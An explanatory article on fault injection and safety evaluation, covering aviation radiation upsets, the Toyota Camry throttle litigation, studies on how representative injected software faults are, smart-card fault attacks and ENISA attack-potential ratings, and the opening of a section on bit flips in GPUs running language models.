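Aviation authorities address corrupted memory mainly by requiring the whole system to be safe. Designers have to assume that any single component can fail during a flight, however unlikely the failure is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic, according to a summary by the aviation training firm Sassofia (2024). If a bit flip could cause an ELAC to break up the aircraft, it is therefore not enough to show that the flip is rare. Another computer, a monitor or a mechanical limit has to prevent the breakup.

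Catastrophic combinations of failures must be extremely improbable, which engineers conventionally read as a probability of less than one in a billion per flight hour. Two guidelines from the engineering society SAE, ARP4754 and ARP4761, describe how to divide such targets among an aircraft's systems and check that the design meets them. Engineers include upsets in this analysis as another source of failure.

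In a 2011 memorandum on electronic hardware, EASA described two steps. The aircraft manufacturer examines how upsets could affect the aircraft as a whole, considering factors such as cruising altitude, and sets design rules for suppliers. Each supplier then identifies the faults that particles can cause in its components and shows what contains them. In January 2018, EASA replaced this guidance with CM-AS-004, a separate certification memorandum on the effects of atmospheric radiation on aircraft systems.

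Such a memorandum explains what EASA expects but is not binding. After the Qantas accident, the ATSB noted that there was still no formal requirement to consider such effects, although EASA had asked for this in recent certifications, including the A380's. More than a decade later, Ferreira and Federico found only guidance documents for particles, and the two main ones did not call for more rigorous analysis of more severe failures. By contrast, regulations specify the lightning and radio fields that aircraft must withstand, and require stricter tests of systems whose failure would be catastrophic.

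The recommended analysis starts from the number of particles at cruising altitude and the sensitivity of each chip. Suppose that 6,000 neutrons an hour pass through each square centimetre, and that each bit of memory presents a target of 10⁻¹⁴ square centimetres. The upset rate is then

*6,000 × 10⁻¹⁴ = 6 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per hour*.

A memory of a million bits would have one upset about every 17,000 hours. Across 6,000 aircraft flying eight hours a day, that is roughly three upsets a day. If the estimated rate is too high for the equipment's safety requirements, engineers either change the design or test the component in a particle beam to get a better estimate.

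With these invented numbers, upsets are routine across the fleet, but if only one of the million bits could make the aircraft pitch down, that bit would flip somewhere in the fleet about once every 950 years. About 2,000 of the bits would have to be dangerous for one such event to be expected within six months of a software release. Airbus could make this comparison with the real figures as a useful check on the explanation it reached by elimination.

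### Abnormal inputs and corrupted state

Airborne software also has to meet DO-178C, a standard that the US aviation body RTCA published in 2011. It requires robustness tests, in which testers subject the software to abnormal inputs and conditions. They might supply a value outside its permitted range, make a program exceed its time allowance or try to trigger a mode change that the requirements forbid. Testers also look for wrong responses to hardware disturbances, such as a fluctuating power supply.

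The 2011 EASA memorandum has a counterpart for custom chips, under which makers should test the chips with abnormal inputs and with unusual clock frequencies, voltages and temperatures. None of this testing involves flipping bits throughout the working memory to see which ones matter.

Developers often expect bad data at a program's inputs. If a tester fed absurd speed readings to the throttle controller that Vinter and colleagues studied, a range check might reject every one, and the tester would learn nothing about what happens when the controller's running total jumps to 69 degrees. The total has no input of its own, so the tester has to write to memory to set it to 69 directly.

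Guidance for DO-178C addresses corrupted state, though mostly through design. According to Daniels, a discussion paper in DO-248C, the standard's companion volume of explanations, lists protections such as checksums over critical areas of memory, watchdog timers and triple copies of critical values. It also advises programmers to limit the number of variables whose corruption could seriously affect the software. A developer can follow all of this advice without measuring how well the protections work. Car makers at least have a recommended method for measuring this in ISO 26262.

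The kind of test that applies depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the system being tested. On Qantas 72, the false angle of attack was an internal error of the air data unit but an input to the flight-control computers. A robustness test that fed those computers pairs of spikes at varying intervals could have found the weakness without altering their memory. But testers would have had to think of the 1.2-second interval or run enough tests to come across it.

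### NASA's study of Toyota's throttle

In a car with an electronic throttle, sensors measure the position of the accelerator pedal and a computer controls how far the throttle opens. During the 2000s many Toyota drivers reported that their cars had accelerated on their own. Toyota recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the pedal or the pedal itself could stick. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked NASA whether the electronics could also be responsible.

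NASA's engineers published their findings in 2011 in *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*. They studied more than 280,000 lines of code from the 2005 Camry with tools that search for programming mistakes, built models of parts of the system, and tested cars and components. They identified two hypothetical ways the electronics could open the throttle wide without storing a trouble code.

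One required two faults in the pedal sensors. The computer compares the signals from the pedal's two sensors, so both would have to go wrong in a matching way to escape notice. NASA found a tin whisker, a hair-thin metal growth, connecting the two signals in a pedal from a car whose owner had complained. This was physical evidence that the first of the two faults occurs. But single faults should be far more common than matching pairs, and they usually store a trouble code. If such pairs were causing many accidents, one would expect the warranty records to show more single faults than they did.

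The other possibility was a software malfunction in the main processor that the separate monitoring chip failed to detect. NASA found no such malfunction. But it wrote that no realistic amount of testing could prove that a system this complex was free of errors, and that the lack of proof of a malfunction did not clear Toyota's electronics. When the government released the report, US transportation secretary Ray LaHood made a stronger claim than NASA had, saying there was no electronic cause.

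NHTSA also examined the data recorders of 58 crashed Toyotas whose drivers had reported unintended acceleration. It judged 39 of the crashes consistent with a driver pressing the accelerator by mistake.

### A dead task in the Camry

In September 2007 Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway in a 2005 Camry when the car sped on and crashed. Bookout was badly injured and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. In *Bookout v. Toyota*, tried in October 2013, the plaintiffs blamed the throttle software. One of their main experts was Michael Barr, a software engineer who had studied Toyota's source code for many months in a secure room.

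Barr's testimony centred on one of the program's tasks, which the court called Task X to protect Toyota's secrets. Task X calculated the throttle angle and also ran the cruise control and many of the fail-safes. The operating system kept a table of which tasks to run, and according to Barr, a single flipped bit in that table could stop Task X while the rest of the engine software kept running. The throttle would then stay where the last command had put it.

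Testers produced this state by changing bits in the memory of real Camrys, and the cars lost control of the throttle. The watchdog timer, which should restart the computer when software hangs, did not react because a part of the program that was still running kept resetting it. Another check could cut the engine's power when the driver braked. But Barr testified that if the driver's foot was already on the brake when the task stopped running, the throttle could stay open until the driver released the brake.

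Barr also argued that the bit flip was plausible. Toyota stored second copies of many variables but not of the operating system's table. NASA had understood that the processor's memory could correct errors, but Barr testified that in the 2005 Camry it could not. Besides a particle strike, a stack overflow could also corrupt the operating system's data by overwriting it. Barr calculated that the program could fill 94% of its stack, not counting functions that call themselves, whereas Toyota had told NASA 41%.

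Toyota's lawyers replied that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal. They emphasised that nobody had found evidence of a dead task in the crashed car, and Barr could not identify the particular error that would have caused the crash. The plaintiffs answered that there would be no such evidence, because Task X itself recorded many of the trouble codes and switching the car off would erase the corrupted memory. They pointed instead to skid marks, which suggested that Bookout had been trying to stop.

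The jury ruled against Toyota, awarded three million dollars in total and found that the company had acted with reckless disregard. The two sides settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. A civil jury decides what is more likely than not, and this one did not have to specify which bit had flipped, or whether a particle or a programming mistake was to blame. That same month a federal judge in California let a case about another 2005 Camry go to trial, although the plaintiff's experts could not identify a precise defect or show how one had caused the crash. The judge held that a jury could infer a defect from the rest of the evidence.

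### A dangerous state and a state that occurs

The tests on the Camrys established what happens once Task X is dead. How often it dies on the road is a different question, and injection cannot answer it because the tester supplies the dead task. As with any fault rate, the answer has to come from elsewhere: physics, records of cars in service, or an analysis of how the software could reach that state. (For a neural network, the corresponding question is whether any real input produces the activation that a tester has injected.)

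Explaining a particular crash requires comparing its possible causes. Suppose, for illustration, that drivers of such cars press the wrong pedal 100 times for every time a throttle task dies, and that both lead equally often to a runaway car. Fault injection can show that a dead task is a possible cause, but the odds would still be 100 to 1 in favour of pedal error. If skid marks like those in Oklahoma were 50 times as likely with a dead task as with pedal error, the odds would fall to 2 to 1. In this example, the skid marks are stronger evidence of what caused the crash than the injection result is. Nobody has measured the real ratio for the Camry, which is partly why engineers still disagree about the verdict.

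Barr's evidence is much stronger as a criticism of the design. The aviation principle requires a designer to assume that a single failure will happen and to prevent a catastrophe anyway. By that standard, one bit that disables both the throttle control and many of its fail-safes is a serious flaw even if it has never flipped on the road. Carmakers in 2005 were not bound by that principle, and ISO 26262 did not yet exist. EASA acted on similar reasoning when it grounded the A320s. It knew of a plausible way for an elevator to overload the aircraft, and an older version of the software removed the risk, so it did not wait for the NTSB to establish what had happened on flight 1230.

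Engineers can do more to find out how often such states occur. The A380 landing gear software that Daniels worked on counted each corruption it repaired and stored the total in memory that survives a loss of power. Daniels suspects the totals are high, especially at cruising altitude, but has never seen them.

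## Experiments on whether injected faults resemble real ones

Engineers can measure the rate of one kind of fault by counting upsets in service, as the A380's landing gear software did. They also know roughly what that fault looks like in memory, because a particle usually flips a single bit. A programmer's mistake has no typical form, and could produce a speed that is slightly wrong, a list with half its entries missing, or a correct speed that arrives too late. An engineer who wants to know how a car copes with defective software has to assume what the defect would do, and may be wrong.

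Since the 1990s, researchers have measured representativeness, or how closely injected faults match real ones in kind and frequency. Their experiments have mostly used ordinary software such as databases and compression libraries. Several common injection techniques have produced faults that match real ones poorly.

### Three ways to imitate a software defect

Suppose a supplier's component converts wheel signals into a speed and passes it to the cruise control. An engineer can test what happens if the component is defective by changing its code, which is called code mutation. For example, the engineer might delete the line that resets a counter. Running the changed program produces the wrong values that this mistake would cause, so the engineer doesn't have to guess them.

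The engineer does have to choose which mistake to inject. G-SWFIT, a widely used mutation technique, uses 13 types of mistake, such as a missing function call or a missing condition, all common among bugs that developers had to fix in released programs. It also limits where each type can be inserted. For example, it deletes an "if" only when the "if" controls five statements or fewer, since a programmer is unlikely to forget the condition on a longer block.

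Another option is to leave the code alone and overwrite the component's internal data while it runs. Most tools for doing this came from research on hardware faults. *On the emulation of software faults by software fault injection* (Madeira, Costa and Vieira, 2000) compared real software faults with what one such tool, Xception, could inject, and found that it could not imitate about 44% of the real faults. Flipping bits can imitate simple mistakes, such as assigning the wrong value, but not mistakes that involve several statements and complex data.

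Engineers can also corrupt the values that cross the component's interface, such as the speed it returns or an error code. This works without the supplier's source code. It is also efficient, since every injection produces an error, whereas many mutations have no effect. But the engineer must again guess what a defective component would return.

### Mutations that the developers would have caught

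*Achieving Representative Faultloads in Software Fault Injection* (Natella, 2011) tested whether the mutations from G-SWFIT resemble the defects that remain in software after its release. Those defects escaped the developers' tests, so a mutation that the tests easily catch is a poor stand-in for them.

Natella mutated two databases, MySQL and PostgreSQL, and RTEMS, an embedded operating system that some safety-critical systems use. Each mutated version contained one fault. Natella ran each version against 50 of the system developers' own regression tests, which check that a change has not broken anything, for a total of more than 3.8 million runs. Natella classed a mutation as unrepresentative if more than half of the 50 tests caught it.

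| System | Mutations | Unrepresentative |
|---|---|---|
| RTEMS | 3,962 | 72.23% |
| PostgreSQL | 32,915 | 23.13% |
| MySQL | 39,539 | 14.57% |

*On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (2012), a journal paper by Natella and three co-authors, reports the main results, including the headline figure of "up to 72 percent".

RTEMS probably did worst because it has the most thorough tests. Its full test suite executes 96% of the code that Natella studied, compared with 76% for MySQL and 66% for PostgreSQL. If this pattern holds generally, unrepresentative mutations are most common in heavily tested software, which includes most of the software that car and aircraft engineers care about.

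The cut-off of half the tests was arbitrary, but it made little difference, because most mutations failed either fewer than a fifth of the tests or more than nine tenths. The criterion is also lenient, which is a more serious problem, because developers would normally investigate a single failed test, let alone 20. Natella's sample sizes imply that only about 30% of the MySQL mutations passed all 50 tests, and those 50 were chosen at random from 469. The share that MySQL's developers could really have missed is therefore well below the 85% that counted as representative.

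Some of the mutations that passed may not be faults, since a changed line can leave a program's behaviour the same. Natella ran about 9,200 of the hardest-to-catch MySQL mutations for 30 minutes each under a demanding database workload. Only 2.4% failed, and among those that had passed all 50 tests, fewer than 1% did. Natella took this as confirmation that such faults are hard to find, but the result would look much the same if many of the mutations were harmless.

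Whether a mutation was representative depended heavily on its location but not on the type of mistake. Missing function calls, wrong values and the other types appeared in statistically indistinguishable proportions among the representative and unrepresentative mutations. In some files and functions, however, the tests easily caught almost every mutation. These tended to be functions with many connections to the rest of the program, and a mistake in a function that hundreds of others rely on will show up in almost any test.

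Natella used this finding to build a filter. It measures each function's length and number of connections, and a decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions) uses these measurements to predict whether mutations there are likely to be representative. In RTEMS the filter would remove 61% of the mutations and raise the representative share from 28% to 54%. The gains were smaller for the databases, about seven percentage points for MySQL and four for PostgreSQL. The decision tree has to learn from functions whose results are already known, which means running part of the time-consuming experiment first. A version that needs no examples and instead groups similar functions reached 44% for RTEMS. Even with the decision tree, the developers' tests would easily catch nearly half of the remaining RTEMS mutations.

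### What a defective library returns

In *An Empirical Study of Injected versus Actual Interface Errors* (2014), Lanzaro, Natella and colleagues used mutations to find out what a defective component passes to the program that calls it. They made 2,957 mutations, one at a time, in the XML library Libxml2, the compression library Libbzip2 and the database engine SQLite. For each mutation, they recorded every value the library wrote to memory that the calling program could reach, and compared this record with one from a run of the unmodified library.

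The mutation had no visible effect in 61.8% of the runs. When a mutation did corrupt shared data, it corrupted a median of 50 to 110 bytes, depending on the library. Fewer than 40% of these mutations corrupted eight bytes or less, one memory word on the test computer. A tool that corrupts a single bit or byte at the interface therefore injects a much smaller error than these mutations typically cause.

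Other tools make a library call return a wrong value, to see whether the calling program copes. Lanzaro and colleagues counted how often a wrong return value came with corrupted memory:

| Library | Wrong return values | With corrupted memory |
|---|---|---|
| Libxml2 | 132 | 73 |
| Libbzip2 | 34 | 34 |
| SQLite | 72 | 72 |
| Total | 238 | 179 (75%) |

The link was stronger for typical error codes. In 76 cases the library wrongly returned −1 or a null pointer (an address that points to nothing), and 71 of these also involved corrupted memory. A calling program might respond correctly to the error code, for example by retrying, and then use data that the failed call had left half-written. A test that injects only the error code would miss this.

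A program that checked only SQLite's return values would also have missed most of its failures. SQLite returned 72 wrong values, but 320 of its runs crashed, hung or gave the wrong output.

In *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces* (2018), Natella, Winter and colleagues reported a larger study, with 10,287 mutations in ten programs for tasks such as route-finding, video compression and playing games. They used Natella's earlier work to choose functions where mutations were more likely to be representative. The mutations corrupted data at the interface in 31.8% of runs, or 55.6% excluding runs where the mutation had no visible effect.

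This study qualifies the finding about error codes. Among the runs with corrupted data, an error signal or both, 45.8% had only corrupted data, 38.2% had only a signal, and 16.0% had both. Fewer than a third of the signals therefore came with corrupted data, compared with 71 of 76 error codes in 2014. Much of the difference is probably because the later study counted crashes and deliberate shutdowns as signals, and a component that stops partway through a call may never return any data.

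Natella and colleagues also found that wrong whole numbers were mostly special values, such as 0 or 1, or numbers close to the correct one. Bit flips were uncommon. In some programs the corrupted data ran to megabytes, while in two game-playing programs it was usually a pair of numbers that represented a bad decision.

These patterns affect how good a safety mechanism looks in tests. The rate check in the earlier car example rejects any change of more than 1 km/h, or 100 units in memory. It would catch a flip in nine of the speed's sixteen bits, so an engineer who tested it with random bit flips would measure 56% coverage. Testing it with offsets of ten units or fewer would give zero coverage, because the check never catches errors that small. An error of ten units is harmless in a speed, but if the number selects an entry from a table, the program will read the wrong entry.

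Both interface studies relied on mutations because collections of real bugs in suitable programs are scarce. Lanzaro and colleagues cite earlier studies as evidence that mutations are a fair substitute. One of these compared 12 real faults with 24 mutations in a small safety-critical program and found that the errors they caused overlapped. This evidence is encouraging but limited. Developers who use mutations to judge the quality of their tests rely on the "coupling hypothesis" that tests good at catching artificial faults are also good at catching real ones. Winter (2023) notes that software fault injection has no established equivalent. A system that tolerates many mutations may well tolerate real defects too, but nobody has shown that it will.

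### Perturbing data without claiming a cause

Jeffrey Voas (1990), in *A dynamic failure model for performing propagation and infection analysis*, took an approach that depends less on what real defects look like. In his model, a fault causes a failure only if the program reaches the faulty code, the code corrupts the program's data, and the corrupted data changes the output. Propagation analysis covers the last step. It estimates the probability that wrong data at a given point would change the output, whatever made the data wrong.

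A tool runs the program on ordinary inputs, pauses it at a chosen point and changes the value of one variable, typically to a nearby value. It then lets the program finish and compares the output with that of an undisturbed run. After many repetitions, the estimate is the fraction of runs in which the output changed. The tool needs no specification of what the program should do, because it checks only whether the two outputs differ.

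Voas gives the example of a program that outputs *x* × *y*, where *y* is almost always zero. A tool can set *x* to almost anything and the output will still be zero. If the code that calculates *x* contains a mistake, nearly every test will miss it. Voas wanted to find such places so that testers could concentrate on them.

Voas (1992), in *PIE*, presents a technique that estimates the probabilities of all three steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all inputs reach a faulty line, that the line then corrupts the data one time in ten, and that the corrupted data changes the output one time in 50. The probability that a random input causes a failure is

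*0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.001*.

A thousand random tests would all miss the fault with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Representativeness matters for the middle number, which depends on the kind of mistake in the line, and for the last number, whose estimate depends on which replacement values the tool chooses. Voas, McGraw and colleagues argue in *A "Crystal Ball" for Software Liability* that different wrong values at the same point in a program often seem to propagate in the same way. If so, the exact value would matter little, though they admit that this is unproven. Natella's finding that the location of a mistake matters and its type does not loosely fits this claim. The rate check is a counterexample, because it stops large errors and lets small ones through.

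Voas and colleagues also report that Hughes, an American engineering company, applied this kind of random corruption to an automated train-control system. The testers did not know which anomalies the system would encounter in service, but they found weaknesses that no other safety method had revealed, and Hughes corrected the code in several places.

### When representativeness matters

The train-control result and the mutation studies are compatible if the need for representative faults depends on the purpose of the test. An engineer looking for weaknesses can inject errors that no known fault produces, but estimating a failure rate or a mechanism's coverage requires faults that match those in service. Lanzaro and colleagues make much the same distinction, noting that representativeness matters less in ordinary testing, where an invalid value is useful if it exposes a failure.

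The RTEMS figures show how far an estimate can go wrong. Suppose that a safety mechanism catches 95% of the mutations that the developers' tests would easily catch, but only 40% of the representative ones (both rates are invented). With the unfiltered mix, in which 28% are representative, the measured coverage would be

*0.72 × 95% + 0.28 × 40% ≈ 80%*.

The coverage would be 40% for the defects that remain in the software. Natella's filter would bring the measured figure down to about 65%, which is still much too high. Even so, an engineer running any of these campaigns would learn that the mechanism misses some faults and could start fixing it.

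Comparisons between designs, like the estimates, depend on whether injected faults resemble real ones, because the choice of faults can change which design looks better. Suppose engineers compare two ways of protecting the speed in the earlier example: a range check, and a second copy with every bit inverted. If they flip single bits in one of the copies, the inverted copy catches every flip and the range check catches only some, so the inverted copy looks better. But if a mistake in the code produces a speed of 377 km/h, the two copies agree and only the range check catches the error. For language models, the same concern is whether tampering results correlate with those of prompt attacks.

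The timing-monitor study by Piper and colleagues suggests that a search for weaknesses doesn't need representative faults at the start. Some of the time limits they injected were not permitted settings, but they still learned from the injections where to look. The evidence that the problem could occur in a car came from analysing the code.

A test that finds no weaknesses is harder to interpret. Voas and colleagues warn against concluding that the software can never produce a bad output, because the tester knows only that it withstood the anomalies tried. The argument for ignoring representativeness therefore applies only to weaknesses that a test finds. If it finds none, how reassuring the result is depends on what the tester injected.

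Even a real weakness may not be worth fixing if nothing can trigger it. Voas and colleagues divide the external problems that could affect a program into those that will happen during its lifetime and those that could happen but never will, and they concede that nobody can tell in advance which is which. Adding a check to fix a weakness uses memory and processor time and may introduce a new mistake, and engineers have to repeat the tests and the fault injection after any change to the code. If a campaign finds 200 weaknesses and a team can fix only 20, the team needs at least a rough idea of which ones are likely to matter, and it cannot get that from the injection results alone.

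This objection has less force when the fix is easy. Adding a range check to one variable may take less time than working out whether a fault could ever corrupt it. When a fix would mean redesigning the system, it makes sense to look for a trigger first, as Piper and colleagues did. Hughes corrected its train-control software without knowing which of the injected corruptions could occur in service, and Voas and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown how much this reduced the risk.

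## Fault attacks in the evaluation of secure chips

Hughes did not know whether the corruptions it injected would ever occur in service, but makers of secure chips have to assume that someone will cause such errors on purpose. The chip in a bank card or passport stores a secret key, which it must protect even from the person holding the card. A thief has the chip, just as anyone who downloads an open language model has its weights, and can practise on similar cards before choosing the most damaging fault.

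A chip works reliably only within certain limits of voltage, clock speed and temperature. An attacker who briefly pushes it outside those limits, or exposes it to light or an electromagnetic disturbance, can make it miscalculate. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists the typical effects. The chip may read a wrong value from memory, hold a wrong value in a register, skip an instruction or reverse the outcome of a test. Corrupting the chip's final message is easier but rarely useful, because the error does not affect the secret calculation.

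### How one wrong signature reveals a key

A digital signature lets anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. In RSA, a widely used signature scheme, the public key includes a number *N*, the product of two secret primes, *p* and *q*. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the secret key, so the scheme depends on *N* being too large to factor. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton (2001) showed in *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* that one faulty signature can be enough to factor *N*. They published the first version of this result in 1997.

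The attack works the same way with very small numbers. Let *p* = 11 and *q* = 13, so that *N* = 143, with a public exponent of 7 and a secret exponent of 103. To sign the message 9, the chip computes

*9¹⁰³ mod 143 = 113*,

where "mod" means the remainder after division. Anyone can check the signature by computing 113⁷ mod 143, which gives 9 again.

Most implementations do the calculation separately modulo each prime, here 11 and 13, then combine the results. With primes of realistic size this is about four times as fast, because each calculation uses much shorter numbers. In this example the two results are 3 and 9. They combine to give 113, the only number below 143 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 11 and 9 when divided by 13.

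Now suppose that a fault changes the second half from 9 to 5. The chip combines 3 with 5 and returns 135. The first half was correct, so 135 and 113 still leave the same remainder when divided by 11, and their difference must be a multiple of 11. The attacker computes the greatest common divisor of that difference and the public number:

*gcd(135 − 113, 143) = gcd(22, 143) = 11*.

This is one of the secret primes, and dividing 143 by it gives the other. Computers find greatest common divisors quickly even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

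The attacker does not need to control the wrong value. Any of the twelve wrong remainders modulo 13 would have given the same factor, and the attack fails only if the fault corrupts both halves. The cryptographer Arjen Lenstra then found that an attacker who knows the message does not need the correct signature. Checking the faulty signature gives 135⁷ mod 143 = 86 instead of 9, and gcd(86 − 9, 143) is again 11.

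No message would achieve this on a working chip, which returns 135 only for the message 86, whose correct signature is 135. An evaluator who sent the chip every possible message and checked every signature would find nothing wrong, even though a single internal error reveals the key.

Boneh and colleagues described their attacks as theoretical. They knew of no published physical experiments, and thought that the sensors in most smart cards would probably make useful faults not worth inducing. ENISA now lists recovering keys from faulty outputs among the attacks that every smart card evaluation must consider.

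A chip's vulnerability depends on how it calculates signatures. Boneh and colleagues estimated that if a chip doesn't use the two-part shortcut, an attacker would need about 1,000 faulty signatures for a 1,024-bit *N*, and each fault would have to flip a single bit in a particular register.

The simplest defence is for the chip to check each signature before releasing it. In the example, the chip would get 86 instead of 9, so it would return nothing. But the check is also code, and a second fault might make the chip skip it. *A Formal Proof of Countermeasures Against Fault Injection Attacks on CRT-RSA* (2014) compares an unprotected version of the calculation with two published defences. One, by Adi Shamir, still allowed many attacks. The other, by Aumüller and colleagues, resisted any one fault, but resisted pairs of faults only under its designers' narrower assumptions about what an attacker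 can do. Such a proof applies only to the faults in its model, so a laboratory still has to attack the actual chip.

### How a laboratory evaluates a smart card

Laboratories usually evaluate secure chips under Common Criteria, an international standard for assessing the security of computing products. The EU's Common Criteria scheme has applied since February 2025 under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024). The developer first writes a document called a security target, which sets out the security requirements that the developer claims the product meets. An accredited laboratory then evaluates the product against these claims, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work and decides whether to issue a certificate. Developers cannot certify their own products, and they must give the laboratory design documents and, where necessary, source code.

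The evaluation includes a vulnerability analysis with five levels, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. A draft European standard for smart card platforms, *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), links the fourth level to attackers with "moderate" attack potential and the fifth to those with "high" potential. Attack potential measures the effort and resources an attack requires.

The laboratory looks for weaknesses in the design and decides which attacks to try. It must consider every type of attack in ENISA's catalogue but doesn't have to carry them all out, and the certification body has to agree to the selection. ENISA also encourages laboratories to look for new attacks. Testing a new chip at the highest level takes about three person-months.

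In fault attack evaluations, testers look for any disturbance that has a visible effect, then refine it towards an effect an attacker could use. An engineer measuring diagnostic coverage for a car would try to avoid selecting faults this way, but it is the purpose of testing a secure chip, since a real attacker would do the same.

### From points to a resistance rating

When the laboratory finds an attack that works, it adds up points for the attack's difficulty. ENISA divides the attack into an identification phase, in which an attacker devises the attack and demonstrates it once, and an exploitation phase, in which the attack is repeated on another card. ENISA assumes that a different attacker carries out the second phase by following written instructions from the first attacker.

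Suppose that a laboratory finds a fault that bypasses the signature check, so that the chip releases a wrong signature. An expert needed three weeks to devise the attack, using documents available only under a non-disclosure agreement and equipment worth €50,000. With instructions, a less skilled person could repeat it in a day. The developer then strengthens the check, and the laboratory finds another attack that gets past the new version but takes more effort. The cases are invented, but the points come from the current table:

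| Factor | First attack: devising | First attack: repeating | Second attack: devising | Second attack: repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 | Over a month: 5 | Under a week: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 | Expert: 5 | Expert: 4 |
| Knowledge of the chip | Restricted: 2 | Public: 0 | Sensitive: 4 | Public: 0 |
| Access to samples | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 | Under 30: 1 | Under 30: 2 |
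| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 13 | 9 | 18 | 14 |

The first attack scores 22 points and the second 32. ENISA converts the total into a rating:

| Points | The chip resists attackers with this potential |
|---|---|
| 31 or more | High |
| 25 to 30 | Moderate |
| 21 to 24 | Enhanced-Basic |
| 16 to 20 | Basic |
| 15 or fewer | None (no rating) |

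The original chip could not get a certificate at the highest level because one attack scored below 31. The strengthened chip could get one, provided that the laboratory finds no easier attack. Repeating the first attack and seeing it fail would not have been enough, because an attacker would adapt to the new check. The laboratory has to adapt its attacks in the same way.

The rating also depends on what the key protects. If every card shares one master key, an attacker who extracts it once does not need to attack a second card, and the laboratory normally awards no points for exploitation. The first attack would then score only 13, too low for any rating. ENISA also gives the example of a card whose individual key is blocked within days of the card being reported lost. An attack that takes a week has no practical use against that card, but an attack on a shared key might be worthwhile even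 if it took a year.

Laboratories often have more access than a real attacker would. They can ask for "open samples", which let them run their own test programs or bypass some of the countermeasures. With these samples, a laboratory can find a weak spot much faster and then attack it on the finished product. To allow for this advantage, the laboratory calculates the score twice. It estimates the effort an attacker would need without open samples, then the effort with them, and adds as many as nine points to the second score for how hard the samples would be to obtain. The lower of the two scores normally counts.

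Attacks that would be impractical without the samples are an exception. If the samples are not publicly available and the developer formally asserts that users of the finished product cannot reach the function the laboratory used, the laboratory discards the score obtained with the samples and rates the attack "not practical", even though it succeeded on the weakened chips.

### What the rating claims

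An attack-potential rating is a laboratory's judgement that attackers up to a stated level of capability cannot break the chip, whereas diagnostic coverage is a percentage. If a developer blocks another thousand faults but leaves the easiest attack untouched, coverage may rise while the rating stays the same.

A chip with a given detection rate can be very weak or very strong, depending on how it responds to the disturbances it detects. Suppose a chip detects 999 of every 1,000 attempted disturbances, and the one it misses gives the attacker a useful wrong signature. For random faults, that would be 99.9% coverage. If the chip ignores the disturbances it detects, an attacker who makes one attempt a second would expect to succeed in under 20 minutes. If it permanently disables itself after the first detection, the attacker would need about 1,000 chips. ENISA treats an attack as not practical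 if repeating it takes more than 500 samples, with a lower threshold for products made in small numbers, and this alone gives a High rating.

The points depend heavily on judgement. Evaluators often estimate the exploitation phase without carrying it out in full, and the distinction between an expert and a proficient attacker is imprecise. If the laboratory had classed the person who devised the first attack as proficient, the score would have fallen from 22 to 19 and the rating from Enhanced-Basic to Basic. Developers can challenge the calculation before certification, and if the parties cannot agree, the certification body decides.

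According to FMV, a Swedish certification body, an AVA_VAN.2 evaluation assures resistance to attackers with Basic potential and would not consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more. Even at the highest level, a laboratory can only rate the attacks it thinks of. A rating of High after three person-months of testing is good evidence that a chip resists known methods, but weaker evidence that no easier attack exists.

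### Ratings age as tools get cheaper

The most obvious criticism of these ratings is that attacks tend to get easier after the evaluation. ENISA accepts this and expects to revise its equipment lists because computing power grows, tools get cheaper and new tools appear.

The laboratory classes equipment mainly by price. Tools that cost up to €10,000 are standard, those up to €200,000 are specialised and anything more expensive is bespoke. If the price of the €50,000 equipment in the example fell below €10,000, the equipment would become standard and count for three points across the two phases instead of seven. The strengthened chip's score would drop from 32 to 28, and its rating from High to Moderate, even though the chip had not changed.

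Knowledge also spreads, so the time and expertise a laboratory needs to develop a new type of attack count towards the score only until a date set by the certification body. Once someone publishes the instructions for an attack, later attackers need to carry out only the exploitation phase, which accounted for 9 of the first attack's 22 points. The assumption that attackers share everything is deliberately pessimistic, since rival criminal groups may keep a profitable method to themselves.

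The EU scheme deals with ageing partly by limiting how long certificates last, normally to a maximum of five years. During that time, the certificate holder has to watch for new vulnerabilities and, where applicable, calculate the attack potential needed to exploit them. If an attacker within the certified level could exploit one and the developer cannot fix it, the certification body must withdraw the certificate. An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), treats a fix for an exploitable vulnerability as a major change, so the laboratory has to evaluate the changed product again, though it can reuse earlier results that still apply. The amendment also made the current version of ENISA's guide binding for certifications begun on or after 29 December 2025.

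An unchanged product can be reassessed if the threats to it have changed. The laboratory that did the original evaluation focuses on the parts of that evaluation that new attacks might affect, especially the vulnerability analysis. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues one that lasts longer. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope.

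Reassessment has no fixed schedule within the five years. Holders can request it, and national authorities must select at least 4% of certificates for checks each year. Random selection at that minimum rate would give a certificate about an 18% chance of being selected over five years, but in practice authorities choose according to risk. Eurosmart (2022), an industry association, describes manufacturers renewing a certificate several times during the product's life.

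Renewing a certificate can keep its claim up to date but does not strengthen chips already in use. A passport may be valid for ten years, twice the normal maximum for a certificate. If a new attack brings a passport's chip below the certified level, the authorities can withdraw the certificate, but the chip will stay in use until the passport is replaced.

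## Hardware faults in chips that run language models

Accidental bit flips can affect language models, as they can the computers in cars and aircraft. Language models mostly run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform thousands of calculations at once. If a particle strike or a voltage fluctuation flips a bit in a GPU's memory or registers, the model may keep running with a wrong number in its weights or activations. Reliability engineers already use fault injection on language models, deliberately altering weights or activations to find out how much a hardware fault can degrade the model's answers.

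### One flipped bit in a floating-point number

The speed in the earlier car example was a whole number, so a single flip could change it by at most 32,768 units. Language models mostly use floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation. In the 16-bit format float16, one bit holds the sign, five hold the exponent and ten hold the fraction. The number 0.5 looks like this:

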